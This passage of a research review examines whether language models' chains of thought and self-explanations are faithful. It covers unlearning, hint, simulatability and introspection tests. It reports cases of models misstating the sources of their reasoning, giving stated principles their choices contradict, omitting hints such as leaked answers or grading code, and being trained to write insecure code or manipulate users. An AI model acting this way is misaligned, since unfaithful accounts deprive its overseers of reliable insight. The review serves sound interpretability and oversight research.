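2. For each sentence, they train a separate copy of the model to make that sentence less likely. They change only one set of matrices in the feed-forward layers, because earlier research had credited these with storing facts.
3. They check that the sentence has become less likely, that answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset have mostly stayed the same, and that the copy still does well on a general test.
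4. They ask the copy the original question without letting it write a chain.

If the answer changes, the sentence counts as faithful. A chain counts as faithful if at least one of its sentences is faithful. A second score measures how far the original answer's probability fell. If it fell from 0.85 to 0.30, for example, the sentence would score 0.55.

For Llama 3 8B, the training reduced the probability of the targeted sentences by an average of 21% to 48%, depending on the dataset, while at least 95% of the answers to the other questions stayed the same. A pass is therefore good evidence that the model's direct answer used something in the sentence. However, the other questions were a random sample, so they would probably not reveal damage to related knowledge. For example, unlearning a sentence about the French government might also weaken the model's knowledge of Paris.

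A chain may fail because the training missed the place where the model stores the information, because the model had another way to reach the answer, or because the sentence played no part. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat the share of chains that pass as a lower bound on the share that are faithful. They also asked people to judge the sentences, and the ones whose removal mattered were often not the ones people found plausible.

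A chain of thought can pass this test and fail the hint test, because this test looks for a stated reason that affected the answer, while the hint test looks for a cause that the chain left out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies unlearning to chains that a hint test had classed as unfaithful, and argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

### Explaining a choice between document and memory

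Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested the reasons models give when a document contradicts their memory. The study used 200 questions and eight models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and then answered.

In 71 pairs of answers to questions about obscure subjects, the same model followed the document under one set of instructions and rejected it under another. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked for the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, whom the document called a politician. Both chains of thought said that he was a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered Comet Ikeya-Seki and that he taught guitar, but the model partly accepted "politician" in one answer and rejected it in the other.

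To compare the chains, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", then measured similarity with text embeddings.

| Chains compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same question, opposite decisions | 0.784 |
| Same question, same decision | 0.817 |
| Different questions | 0.140 |

So the facts a model recites about a subject do little to predict whether it will follow the document. But the result is weaker evidence that the reasoning chains misstated their source. Embeddings mainly reflect a text's topic, and adding "not" can reverse an argument but barely change the similarity score. The removed phrases are also the ones most likely to name the source.

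GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed with its decision. In the five pairs of GPT-4o's reasoning chains that Jeripity Venkata read, the model stated specific facts, such as a birthplace in Norway, when it received the document after giving its own answer. When instructed to use its own knowledge, it said it lacked specific knowledge. In the models with extended reasoning, the internal reasoning differed more between opposite decisions than the text shown to users did, though most of this difference came from Gemini.

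The confidence ratings were weakly related to what the models knew. For obscure subjects, models gave slightly higher ratings when they had answered the question correctly before seeing the document. The correlation was 0.134, so it accounts for about 2% of the variation in the ratings. Models were also more likely to follow the document when they gave lower ratings. The models gave each rating after their reasoning and just before their answer, so the rating may partly reflect the argument they had just written.

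Claude's confidence ratings had almost no relation to its decisions overall. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to Claude following the document with high confidence even when told to use its own knowledge. A better explanation may be that the overall figure includes answers based only on the document, where the rating meant confidence in the document and almost every answer followed it. Without those answers, Claude's confidence and decisions had a fairly strong correlation of −0.587 for obscure subjects.

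Some chains of thought misreported their source. An automatic check flagged 15.2% of the Llama 4 Maverick answers that followed the document for claiming independent knowledge of the false fact. About 40% of flagged cases were false alarms, so the true rate is probably closer to 9%. In one correctly flagged case, the document placed The Hague in Douglas County, and the model wrote that it had found a village of that name in Douglas County, Nebraska, although no such village exists.

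### Predicting a model from its explanation

Hint tests can use only the answers that a hint changed. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such answers become rarer as models improve, which leaves the tests with less to measure. The researchers instead measure simulatability by checking how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

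For example, a model reads a patient's profile, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, receives the profile, the decision and another patient's profile from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. The predictor predicts what the first model will decide about the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers check both predictions against the first model's actual decision about the second patient.

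The score, called normalised simulatability gain (NSG), compares the predictor's accuracy in the two conditions:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose accuracy is 0.80 without explanations and 0.86 with them. The NSG is then (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.30. The explanations reduced errors from 20 to 14 per hundred predictions, a 30% reduction. An NSG of 1 means that predictions are perfect with explanations, and a negative NSG means that the explanations made predictions worse.

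Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. They used 7,000 pairs of questions and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with NSGs from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average NSG over all models was 42.8% for a diabetes dataset and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. No explanation could have brought the NSG to 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers measured an NSG of 35.6% and estimated a ceiling of 77.8%.

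Some explanations were badly misleading. In a closer analysis of ten models, all five predictors guessed wrong in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, even though they had the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men.

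These results are good evidence that stated reasons contain information about how a model will behave, but weaker evidence about the process behind an answer. An observer who believed Claude's account of carrying the 1 would predict its sums correctly but be wrong about the mechanism, because the method Claude describes and the one it uses give the same totals. The prompt also supplies most of the relevant information, so the test mainly shows how well models describe the way they weigh that information and shows little about which stored facts they recall.

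### Does a model have privileged access to its own reasons?

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of its source. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer to the same question.

| Family of the model being predicted | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
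| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The second model had the same question and gave the same answer, so its explanation could include anything that can be inferred from them. If the first model's own explanation still leads to better predictions, it must contain additional information about that model. This advantage remained even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. But the advantage is small, and another model's explanation gave most of the same improvement.

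This result could also arise because a model that reasons before answering can draw on its chain of thought when it explains itself, while the other model cannot see that chain. This is unlikely to be the whole reason, since the Gemma models do not write such chains and still had a small advantage. The order of the text could matter too, because the researchers randomly varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, and an explanation that comes first can influence the answer.

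A model's general habits could have the same effect. If a model usually treats age as important in heart disease, that habit will affect both its decisions and its explanations. Its explanation of one decision will then fit its next decision better than an explanation from a model with different habits would, even if the model has no access to how it reached the first decision. Researchers could test this by showing the model an identical answer from another model and asking it to explain why the other model gave that answer. If this explanation predicted the first model's behaviour as well as its explanation of its own answer did, general habits would be enough to account for the advantage.

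### An attempt to make explanations more faithful

Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithfulness Serum*, tried to improve explanations without retraining the model. They first calculate how much each token of the question contributed to the answer, using layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces the answer's score back through the layers. While the model writes its explanation, they increase its attention to the tokens that contributed most:

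*A*′ = *A* + α*R*

*A* is the attention a question token would normally get, *R* is its relevance on a scale from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength. For Llama 3.1 8B, α was 0.06, so a token with a relevance of 0.5 got 0.03 more attention. The researchers chose the highest α that did not make the text repetitive and applied the change in three middle layers.

They scored the method with a hint test, using questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. After the model answered, they asked it to explain its choice, using either a general question or one about outside hints. Another language model judged whether the explanation mentioned the hint and relied on it. The table gives the share of Llama's explanations that passed before and after the intervention, for 1,000 examples of each hint.

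| Source of the hint | General question | Question about hints |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to the answer | 8.6% → 15.9% | 48.3% → 62.3% |
| Data attached to the question | 3.0% → 10.0% | 7.2% → 13.4% |
| An expert's opinion | 36.1% → 47.7% | 59.4% → 65.6% |
| Grading code | 2.8% → 10.7% | 24.5% → 25.8% |

The intervention helped in every row, but simply asking about hints helped more for three of the four hints. A separate keyword check also showed improvements in all these cases.

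The test rewards explanations that mention the hint, and the intervention increases attention to influential parts of the question, which includes the hint. A fairer test would also include hints that did not change the answer. If the altered model cited those just as often, the intervention would only have made it more likely to mention hints, whether or not they affected its answer. Alon and colleagues also calculate relevance only for words in the question, so their method cannot identify a fact stored in the weights. If a model recalled "Paris", the method could direct the model's attention to "France" but not to whatever in the weights links France to Paris.

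## How can a test of stated reasons itself be checked?

A test of stated reasons can give the wrong result for an explanation, and nobody can check that result directly because doing so would require a complete account of how the model reached its answer.

Tests often disagree about the same model. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank applied existing tests to 11 open models on five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table shows the share of explanations that passed on one task, deciding whether one statement follows from another. The inserted-word test applies to explanations written after the answer, and the other five apply to chains of thought. In the filler-token test, the researcher replaces the whole chain with dots, and the chain passes if the answer changes.

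| Test | LLaMA 2 7B, base version | LLaMA 2 7B, chat version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 65% | 52% | 58% |
| Hint | 1% | 38% | 100% |
| Cutting the chain short | 53% | 27% | 0% |
| Filler tokens | 57% | 27% | 0% |
| Adding a mistake | 58% | 18% | 0% |
| Rewording | 47% | 71% | 100% |

GPT-2, a small model from 2019, hardly ever changed its answer in the chain-of-thought tests. An unchanged answer passes the hint and rewording tests but fails the other three, so GPT-2 scored 100% on some tests and 0% on others. The chat version of LLaMA 2 did better than the base version on two tests and worse on four, so whether chat training seems to have helped also depends on the test. Scores also varied between repeated runs because the model wrote a new explanation each time.

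### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness. In each test, the researcher edits some text and compares the model's outputs without looking at how the model computed them. Passing therefore shows only that the outputs are consistent with each other. Parcalabescu and Frank consider this self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. One part of a network could produce the answers and another part the explanations, and the two could agree without sharing any weights.

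Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, which gets somewhat closer to the model's internal process. It masks tokens of the question in many combinations to estimate how much each contributed to the answer and how much each contributed to the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists of contributions. In an invented example, "capital" contributes 0.2 to the answer and "France" contributes 0.8. If they contribute the same amounts to the explanation, the score is 1. If the amounts are swapped, it is 0.47. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP still measures self-consistency rather than faithfulness. Claude's account of carrying the 1, for example, could depend on the same digits as its actual method of adding and still describe the wrong method.

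One reply is that behaviour under intervention is the best evidence available. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, treats a chain of thought as faithful if the model's behaviour matches the chain's reasoning both on the original prompt and on one that changes the factors described as decisive. The reply works for claims about behaviour. If a model writes that it would have named another city if the French government were based there, researchers can test that claim by observing its answers in such cases. But the reply does not work for claims about mechanism, because two mechanisms can give the same answers in every case anyone tries.

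The objection also applies less to tests that examine the model's internal process. The unlearning test of Tutek and colleagues changes the model's weights. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) intervenes on activations. It identifies concepts that are active both when the model answers directly and when it writes a chain of thought, removes them from the direct run, and measures how far the answer's probability falls. Researchers still need to check whether a high score on these tests indicates a faithful explanation.

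### Building a pair with a known answer

Researchers can compare tests without fully understanding a model if they know which of two explanations is more faithful. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defined the diagnosticity of a test as the probability that it scores the more faithful explanation of a pair higher. That study was about importance scores for parts of the input, so random scores could serve as the unfaithful explanation. Random text would not make a meaningful written explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, therefore wrote two sensible explanations and altered the model so that only one of them should be faithful. They call the method Causal Diagnosticity:

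1. Choose a question, such as "Is Paris the capital of France?"
2. Make two edited versions of the model that should both answer "No" for different reasons. One has the false fact that Berlin is the capital of France, and the other has the false fact that London is.
3. Write an explanation of the answer "No" to fit each edit. One gives the reason that the capital is Berlin, and the other that it is London.
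4. Apply the test to both explanations, using the Berlin version of the model. The test gets one point if the Berlin explanation scores higher, half a point for a tie, and nothing if the London explanation scores higher.
5. Average the points over all pairs. A test that assigns random scores would average 0.5.

With invented numbers, the filler-token test might give these results for the Berlin version:

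| Explanation | Probability of "No" with the explanation | Probability of "No" with dots instead | Drop | Did the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | No |
| London is the capital | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | No |

If the test scores each explanation by the drop in probability, the Berlin explanation scores higher and the test gets one point. If the test only records whether the answer changed, both explanations fail and the test gets half a point for the tie. Continuous scores can therefore distinguish explanations that get the same yes-or-no score.

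### Which tests did best?

Zaman and Srivastava used four tasks:

- *Fact-checking.* The model answers questions such as "Is Rihanna a singer?" after an edit has made her a researcher or a lawyer.
- *Analogy.* The model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with a country. One version has Paris as the capital of France, and the other has Lyon as the capital but still has Paris as a French city. Both should answer "France".
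- *Counting.* The model counts the fruits among an apple, a dog and a grape. In one version the apple is an animal and the dog is a fruit, so the total is still two.
- *Multi-step reasoning.* The model combines several facts, for example to decide whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood. The edits give Baldwin three or four children, and Eastwood has seven.

The table shows the continuous scores for tests of chains of thought, with Qwen2.5-7B first and Gemma-2-9B second. The tests run left to right from best to worst overall rank.

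| Task | Filler tokens | Cutting the chain short | Adding a mistake | CC-SHAP | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.556 / 0.525 |
| Analogy | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.535 / 0.430 |
| Counting | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.425 / 0.385 |
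| Multi-step | 0.682 / 0.585 | 0.468 / 0.435 | 0.542 / 0.402 | 0.442 / 0.488 | 0.448 / 0.525 |

Only the filler-token test, in its continuous form, scored above chance (0.5) by a statistically significant margin on every task with both models. Its yes-or-no form scored between 0.444 and 0.500, no better than chance. On Qwen, continuous scores were higher than yes-or-no scores in 12 of 16 comparisons, and three of the four exceptions were for rewording.

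The success of filler tokens is less impressive than it looks. Zaman and Srivastava usually edited the model by putting the new fact into its prompt, where it stayed throughout the test. In one variant, they replaced the whole explanation with a single group of three symbols, and Qwen's score on fact-checking rose to the same 0.948 for dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs and pilcrows. The choice of symbol makes no difference because both members of a pair have the same prompt once the explanation is replaced. As long as the model gives the same answer with both explanations, the probability after replacement cancels out, like the two values of 0.60 in the example. The test then only compares the model's confidence after reading an explanation that repeats a fact from its prompt with its confidence after reading one that contradicts that fact. Outside this experiment, an unfaithful explanation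 could also get a high score just by making the model more confident in its answer.

Cutting an explanation short has a different weakness, because a broken sentence may itself change the model's answer. In one example, the edited fact was that Satchel Paige plays hurling, and the question was whether he plays baseball. Cutting the explanation off after "Satchel Paige profess" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.96 to 0.05, and the broken sentence may have caused part of that fall. When Zaman and Srivastava cut explanations at more natural places, the two models' scores moved closer together on every task except analogy.

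An earlier version of the paper reached a different conclusion. It gave no credit for ties and reported that all the tests often failed to beat chance. It also ranked rewording as the most reliable test, while the published version ranks it last among the chain-of-thought tests. The handling of ties cannot explain all the changes. The filler-token test originally scored 0.280 on fact-checking with Gemma. Even if every pair it failed to win had been a tie, half points would have raised this only to 0.640, and the published score is 0.893. Another possible cause is how the researchers counted cases where altering the explanation made the answer *more* likely, which the published version says affects the results considerably.

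### Does the method create the difference it needs?

Causal Diagnosticity works only if the edit succeeds. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured how often the edited model gave a higher probability to the text of the explanation that fitted the edit. It did so nearly always on fact-checking but less than half the time on analogy, probably because the false capitals conflicted with well-known facts. They therefore call the analogy results unreliable, which include CC-SHAP's 0.939, the highest score in the table.

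They also edited Qwen's weights with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can change thousands of facts at once. The score for filler tokens fell from 0.828 to 0.498 on fact-checking and from 0.630 to 0.496 on counting, though it rose on analogy. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the editing method makes little difference overall, because only the fact-checking results differed significantly. On fact-checking, the weight edits often failed, which could explain the drop. But on counting they worked better than the prompt edits, and the score still fell to chance. The high scores may therefore apply mainly to knowledge in the prompt rather than facts stored in the model's weights.

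The edit also has to change how the model reaches its answer. On fact-checking, it should at least turn a "Yes" into a "No". On the other three tasks, the right answer is the same before and after the edit, so a correct answer is no evidence that the model used the new fact. A model edited to have Lyon as the capital might still answer "France" because it associates Paris with France. A stricter check would ask a question whose answer depends on the edit, such as whether Rihanna is more likely to work in a laboratory or a court. Zaman and Srivastava note that other researchers have built checks on the consequences of edits, but creating them for these tasks would have taken too much work.

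Finally, the researchers wrote the explanations to mention the edited fact, which a model might not do. When Qwen wrote its own, filler tokens scored between 0.485 and 0.528, and rewording ranked first. On analogy and counting, Qwen's explanations often left out the edit, so it was unclear which explanation in a pair was more faithful. That problem seems less likely to explain the drop on fact-checking, from 0.828 to 0.485. Zaman and Srivastava report that the overall differences between the researchers' explanations and Qwen's were not statistically significant, but the change in ranking is a reason not to treat filler tokens as the best test in general.

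The method also cannot evaluate the inserted-word test, because that test requires the model to write a new explanation after the input changes. For the same reason, it cannot evaluate the hint test, which has produced much of the evidence about what chains of thought leave out.

### Other ways to compare tests

Another approach is to control how a model learns to reason. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained small models on an arithmetic-like task with one written step between problem and answer, and added varying amounts of noise to the training data. Once the noise in the steps passed a threshold, the models' reasoning chains became much less consistent, and changing the written step hardly affected the answer. These two measures of unfaithfulness rose together, so tests can agree when noisy training data makes the written steps unreliable.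 However, the study controlled only the data, not the process inside the models.

Sun reports that Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) came closer to knowing the process by designing tasks where the model's output can reveal which intermediate computations must have occurred. Sun also reports that Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) found a problem with the unlearning test, since scores can change substantially even when a model unlearns irrelevant or shuffled text. A changed answer is therefore weaker evidence that a sentence mattered unless unlearning unrelated text changes the answer much less.

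*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) checks tests against labels from human annotators, who read the question, the chain of thought and the answer, then mark the chain faithful, unfaithful or uncertain. They look for signs of unfaithfulness such as gaps, contradictions and reasons that seem made up afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg ruled out this kind of judgement because annotators cannot see how the model reached its answer. A test that agrees with these labels may therefore detect incoherent chains but miss a coherent chain that the model did not use.

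Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to write chains of thought that score well on one faithfulness test, then checked whether scores on other tests also improved. If the tests measure the same thing, the gains should carry over. This method does not require knowing which chains are faithful.

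Training towards tests that alter the chain improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Training towards the unlearning score improved scores on tests that alter the chain in 24 of 30 cases on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions. Training towards one test that alters the chain improved the score on another such test less often, in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If improvement and decline were equally likely, we would expect 36 of 72 to improve.

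Sun, Wang and colleagues conclude that the tests capture related but distinct properties. This fits their reading of the trained models' chains of thought, in which training on the unlearning test led to more explicit use of relevant facts, while training on the other tests mostly made the reasoning and the answer agree. Gains shared between tests are limited evidence that the tests measure a common property, because training could change something else that affects both scores, such as the model's confidence.

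### What depends on the choice of test

Claims about what percentage of a model's explanations are faithful depend heavily on the test. Claims that one model explains itself more faithfully than another, or that training made a model more faithful, also depend heavily on the test unless several tests with different weaknesses agree.

Some narrower findings depend less on how well a test ranks explanations. If a hint changed the answer and the chain omits it, the chain is incomplete, whatever its score on filler tokens. Adding a mistake to the chain was a poor way to identify the faithful explanation in Causal Diagnosticity, but it can still show how much an answer depends on the chain's text. For example, Resck and colleagues found that a one-word mistake affected answers to recall questions more often in Yoruba than in English.

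Simulatability also scored close to 0.5 in Zaman and Srivastava's experiment, but this gives little reason to doubt the results of Mayne and colleagues. Zaman and Srivastava had a small model predict the answer to the same question the explanation was about. The Berlin and London explanations both make it obvious that the answer is "No", so their scores should usually tie. Mayne and colleagues had observers predict answers to different questions, where two explanations of the same answer can lead to different predictions.

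## Can a model report what it learned in training?

If a user asks a model where it learned that Paris is the capital of France, it may well name an encyclopaedia article. Ordinary training gives it no obvious way to identify the source. Each update changes the weights to make the next token more probable, but doesn't record which document caused the change. The model can still produce a likely source, because its training text often mentions where facts come from.

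When a model names a likely source, it is often wrong. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies of references that chatbots wrote from memory. The chatbots invented 86% of the references in one study and up to 91.4% in another. They also misattributed 24% to 46% of the references that were to real works. Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, so newer models may do better.

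### Adding labels to the training text

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to supply the missing labels. They made 100,000 short documents about invented people, such as Lora Johnston, who works at Microsoft Teams. Each fact was in only one document, and each document had its own identifier. They then trained TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, in two stages:

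1. Continue pretraining on the documents with the identifiers inserted.
2. Fine-tune the model to answer a question and then give the identifier of the document that states the answer, using questions about half of the documents.

Khalifa and colleagues tested the model on the other half of the documents, whose identifiers it had seen but never practised citing. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those answers. When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model could hardly cite these documents. The researchers think it had linked the identifier to the whole text instead of to single facts. One remedy was to have the model write out the rest of the document between its answer and the identifier. The model also needed to see each document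 several times, with the sentences in a different order each time.

Each identifier joined the first three letters of the surnames in its document, so a question about Lora Johnston reveals part of "bro-goo-aus-joh". Khalifa and colleagues found that questions about two people with the same surname led to quite different identifiers, so the surname alone did not determine the choice. Their test with random eight-digit identifiers is more convincing because these contain no such hint. The model still chose the right one for 39.8% of its correct answers.

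Huang and colleagues moved to real documents and used their titles as identifiers. Their simpler method adds the title at the end of each passage. The fuller method also trains the model on synthetic questions and answers that restate the facts in many ways. Some questions name a title and ask for a fact from that document, and others require an answer that cites the right titles. This added about seven times as much text as the original documents contained. The table shows the percentage of Qwen 2.5 7B's citations that were correct. In the first two rows, a citation counted as correct if another model judged that the cited document supported the claim. In the last two, it had to match the document that the question came from.

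| Documents | Fine-tuned to cite, no labelled documents | Titles added | Titles and restated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Invented documents | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% |

The first column shows how well a model can do by guessing. A Wikipedia title is usually the name of a person, place or thing, so a model asked about Paris can cite "Paris" without remembering the article. Titles of scientific papers are much harder to guess.

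Huang and colleagues tested whether the fuller method only taught the model to guess titles. For each question and its answer, they ranked all 6,822 titles of the invented documents by similarity in meaning. The model's citations were correct 55.9% of the time when the right title was among the closest matches, and 40.0% of the time when it ranked 761st on average. Guessing from meaning helps, but the model must also have learned links between facts and titles.

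With more repetitions of the labelled documents, the model could give the title for 74.6% of full documents, up from 27.0%, but for only 6.0% of its own answers, down from 7.8%.

### Does a correct identifier name a cause?

Both studies score citations by whether they name a supporting document, and neither tests whether that document influenced the answer. This hardly matters for Khalifa and colleagues' invented people, since the model could have learned each fact from only one document. With real text, a document can easily support an answer without having influenced it. Qwen's original pretraining almost certainly included text about Paris, long before Huang and colleagues showed it a labelled article. It could answer from that older knowledge and cite the article it saw later.

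The fuller method may encourage this, because part of it trains the model to supply a title for an answer it has already written. This is close to what Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The model may also have learned a fact mainly from the synthetic restatements, so the title it gives would be that of the document they came from.

To test whether a cited document contributed to a model's answer, researchers could plant each fact in two labelled documents, one of which appears much more often in training. They would record which document the model cites, then retrain it once without the cited document and once without the other. If the model tends to cite the document that contributed more to its answer, removing that document should usually lower the answer's probability more than removing the other.

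### Facts that no document states

A model can also learn a fact that appears in none of its training documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five hidden cities, which were given names such as "City 50337" (Paris). One example gave the distance between City 50337 and Sydney as 16,900 km. Each hidden city had 5,045 examples, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden ones, so no single example gave the answer away. When asked to identify the hidden cities without reasoning in writing, the model was right 56% of the time on average over the five cities and ten training runs.

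A model might often name Paris regardless of what it had learned, so for most of their tests, Treutlein and colleagues compared the probability of the right answer with the average probability of that same answer when the question was about other hidden items. The models beat the baselines on all five tasks, but not always by much. After training only on inputs and outputs, they could define simple functions such as *x* + 14 but had trouble with more complex ones. When the training data mixed two unnamed functions, they identified the pair poorly, though better than chance.

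In another task, the models had to learn from single coin flips whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' stated answers were not very accurate, but the probabilities they assigned to the answer "0.8" were enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly.

The models probably worked out the hidden facts during training, rather than by recalling the examples when asked. GPT-3.5 did worse on every task when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them, and it essentially failed to identify the cities. The comparison is not quite fair, because fine-tuning used far more examples, but going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt made little difference.

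Thousands of documents influenced the model's knowledge that City 50337 is Paris, but no single one supports it. If the model had to cite one source for this knowledge, the citation would be misleading.

### Describing a trained habit

Betley and colleagues (2025) studied whether models can describe behaviour that they learned only from examples. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley and colleagues' fine-tuned models could do this without being trained to report on themselves. Bozoukov and colleagues repeated three of the experiments on open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. They trained models to prefer risky bets, to write insecure code, or to get a user to say a secret word that the model itself must not say, and then asked them questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?"

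The models described their behaviour correctly in 100% of answers about risk and 85% of answers about code, even when training changed only one layer with the simplest possible kind of update. The figures were 66% for the secret word "ring" and 56% for "spring". Changing all layers with larger updates raised the figures for the secret words to 72% and 68%.

Bozoukov and colleagues got nearly the same results without fine-tuning, by adding a fixed list of numbers (a steering vector) to the model's activations. Training may therefore simply make words about risk more likely everywhere, both in the model's choices and in what it writes about itself. If so, the model could accurately answer "risk" without relying on any representation of its own habits.

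A vector from the risk experiment produced correct descriptions of insecure code in only 18% to 22% of answers. This suggests the effect is specific to what the model learned, but the result is also consistent with the simple explanation. A useful control would be to ask the same model what a stranger prefers. If it also answers "risk" for the stranger, its answer about itself is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

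### Predicting its own answers

If a model has access to facts about itself that outsiders lack, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. The simulatability study by Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage of this kind for explanations. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested predictions directly. They asked a model to predict a property of its answer to a prompt, such as the second character, and compared the prediction with its actual answer. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should predict "u".

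Models were poor at predicting their own behaviour until Binder and colleagues fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of it. They also fine-tuned a second model to predict the first, using the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

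In a further test, researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. It was therefore not just repeating facts about itself that it had memorised in the earlier training.

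Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then identifies the property. The second model cannot do this because it has different weights. If they are right, the advantage is real but provides little evidence about explanations, because a model could simulate the answer "Paris" without any information about why it gives that answer or where it learned it.

Self-simulation would also explain why the models could not predict properties of long answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user, with an accuracy of 74.5% against GPT-4o's 76.5%.

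### Noticing an inserted concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether reports depend on a model's internal state by changing that state. The test has four steps:

1. Record the model's activations just before it replies to "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. The difference is a vector for the concept of bread.
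2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Add the vector at one layer while the model reads the question and replies.
4. Count a success only if the reply is coherent, reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and names the right concept.

Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answered with no, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain the result. To test whether the model was claiming to detect a thought so that it could talk about bread, Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The detection rate hardly changed, at 18%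 of 50 trials.

Lindsey also wrote the out-of-place word "bread" into a conversation as the model's own reply. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey inserted the vector for "bread" into the model's activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account therefore depended on its earlier activations, as a faithful account should, but the intervention also made the account false.

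Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect only that something is unusual and then guess what it is. The vector itself makes the injected word more likely, so a model could name the right concept without having recognised it. They repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two large open models and measured detection and correct naming separately:

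| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an injected thought, at the best layer for this | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Names the right concept, at the best layer for this | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete words, but if the models had partly recognised the concept, the guesses should have been related to it. Some cues also affected naming much more than detection. When the concept word had already appeared in the conversation as the model's own reply, correct naming at one layer of Qwen rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while detection rose by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer.

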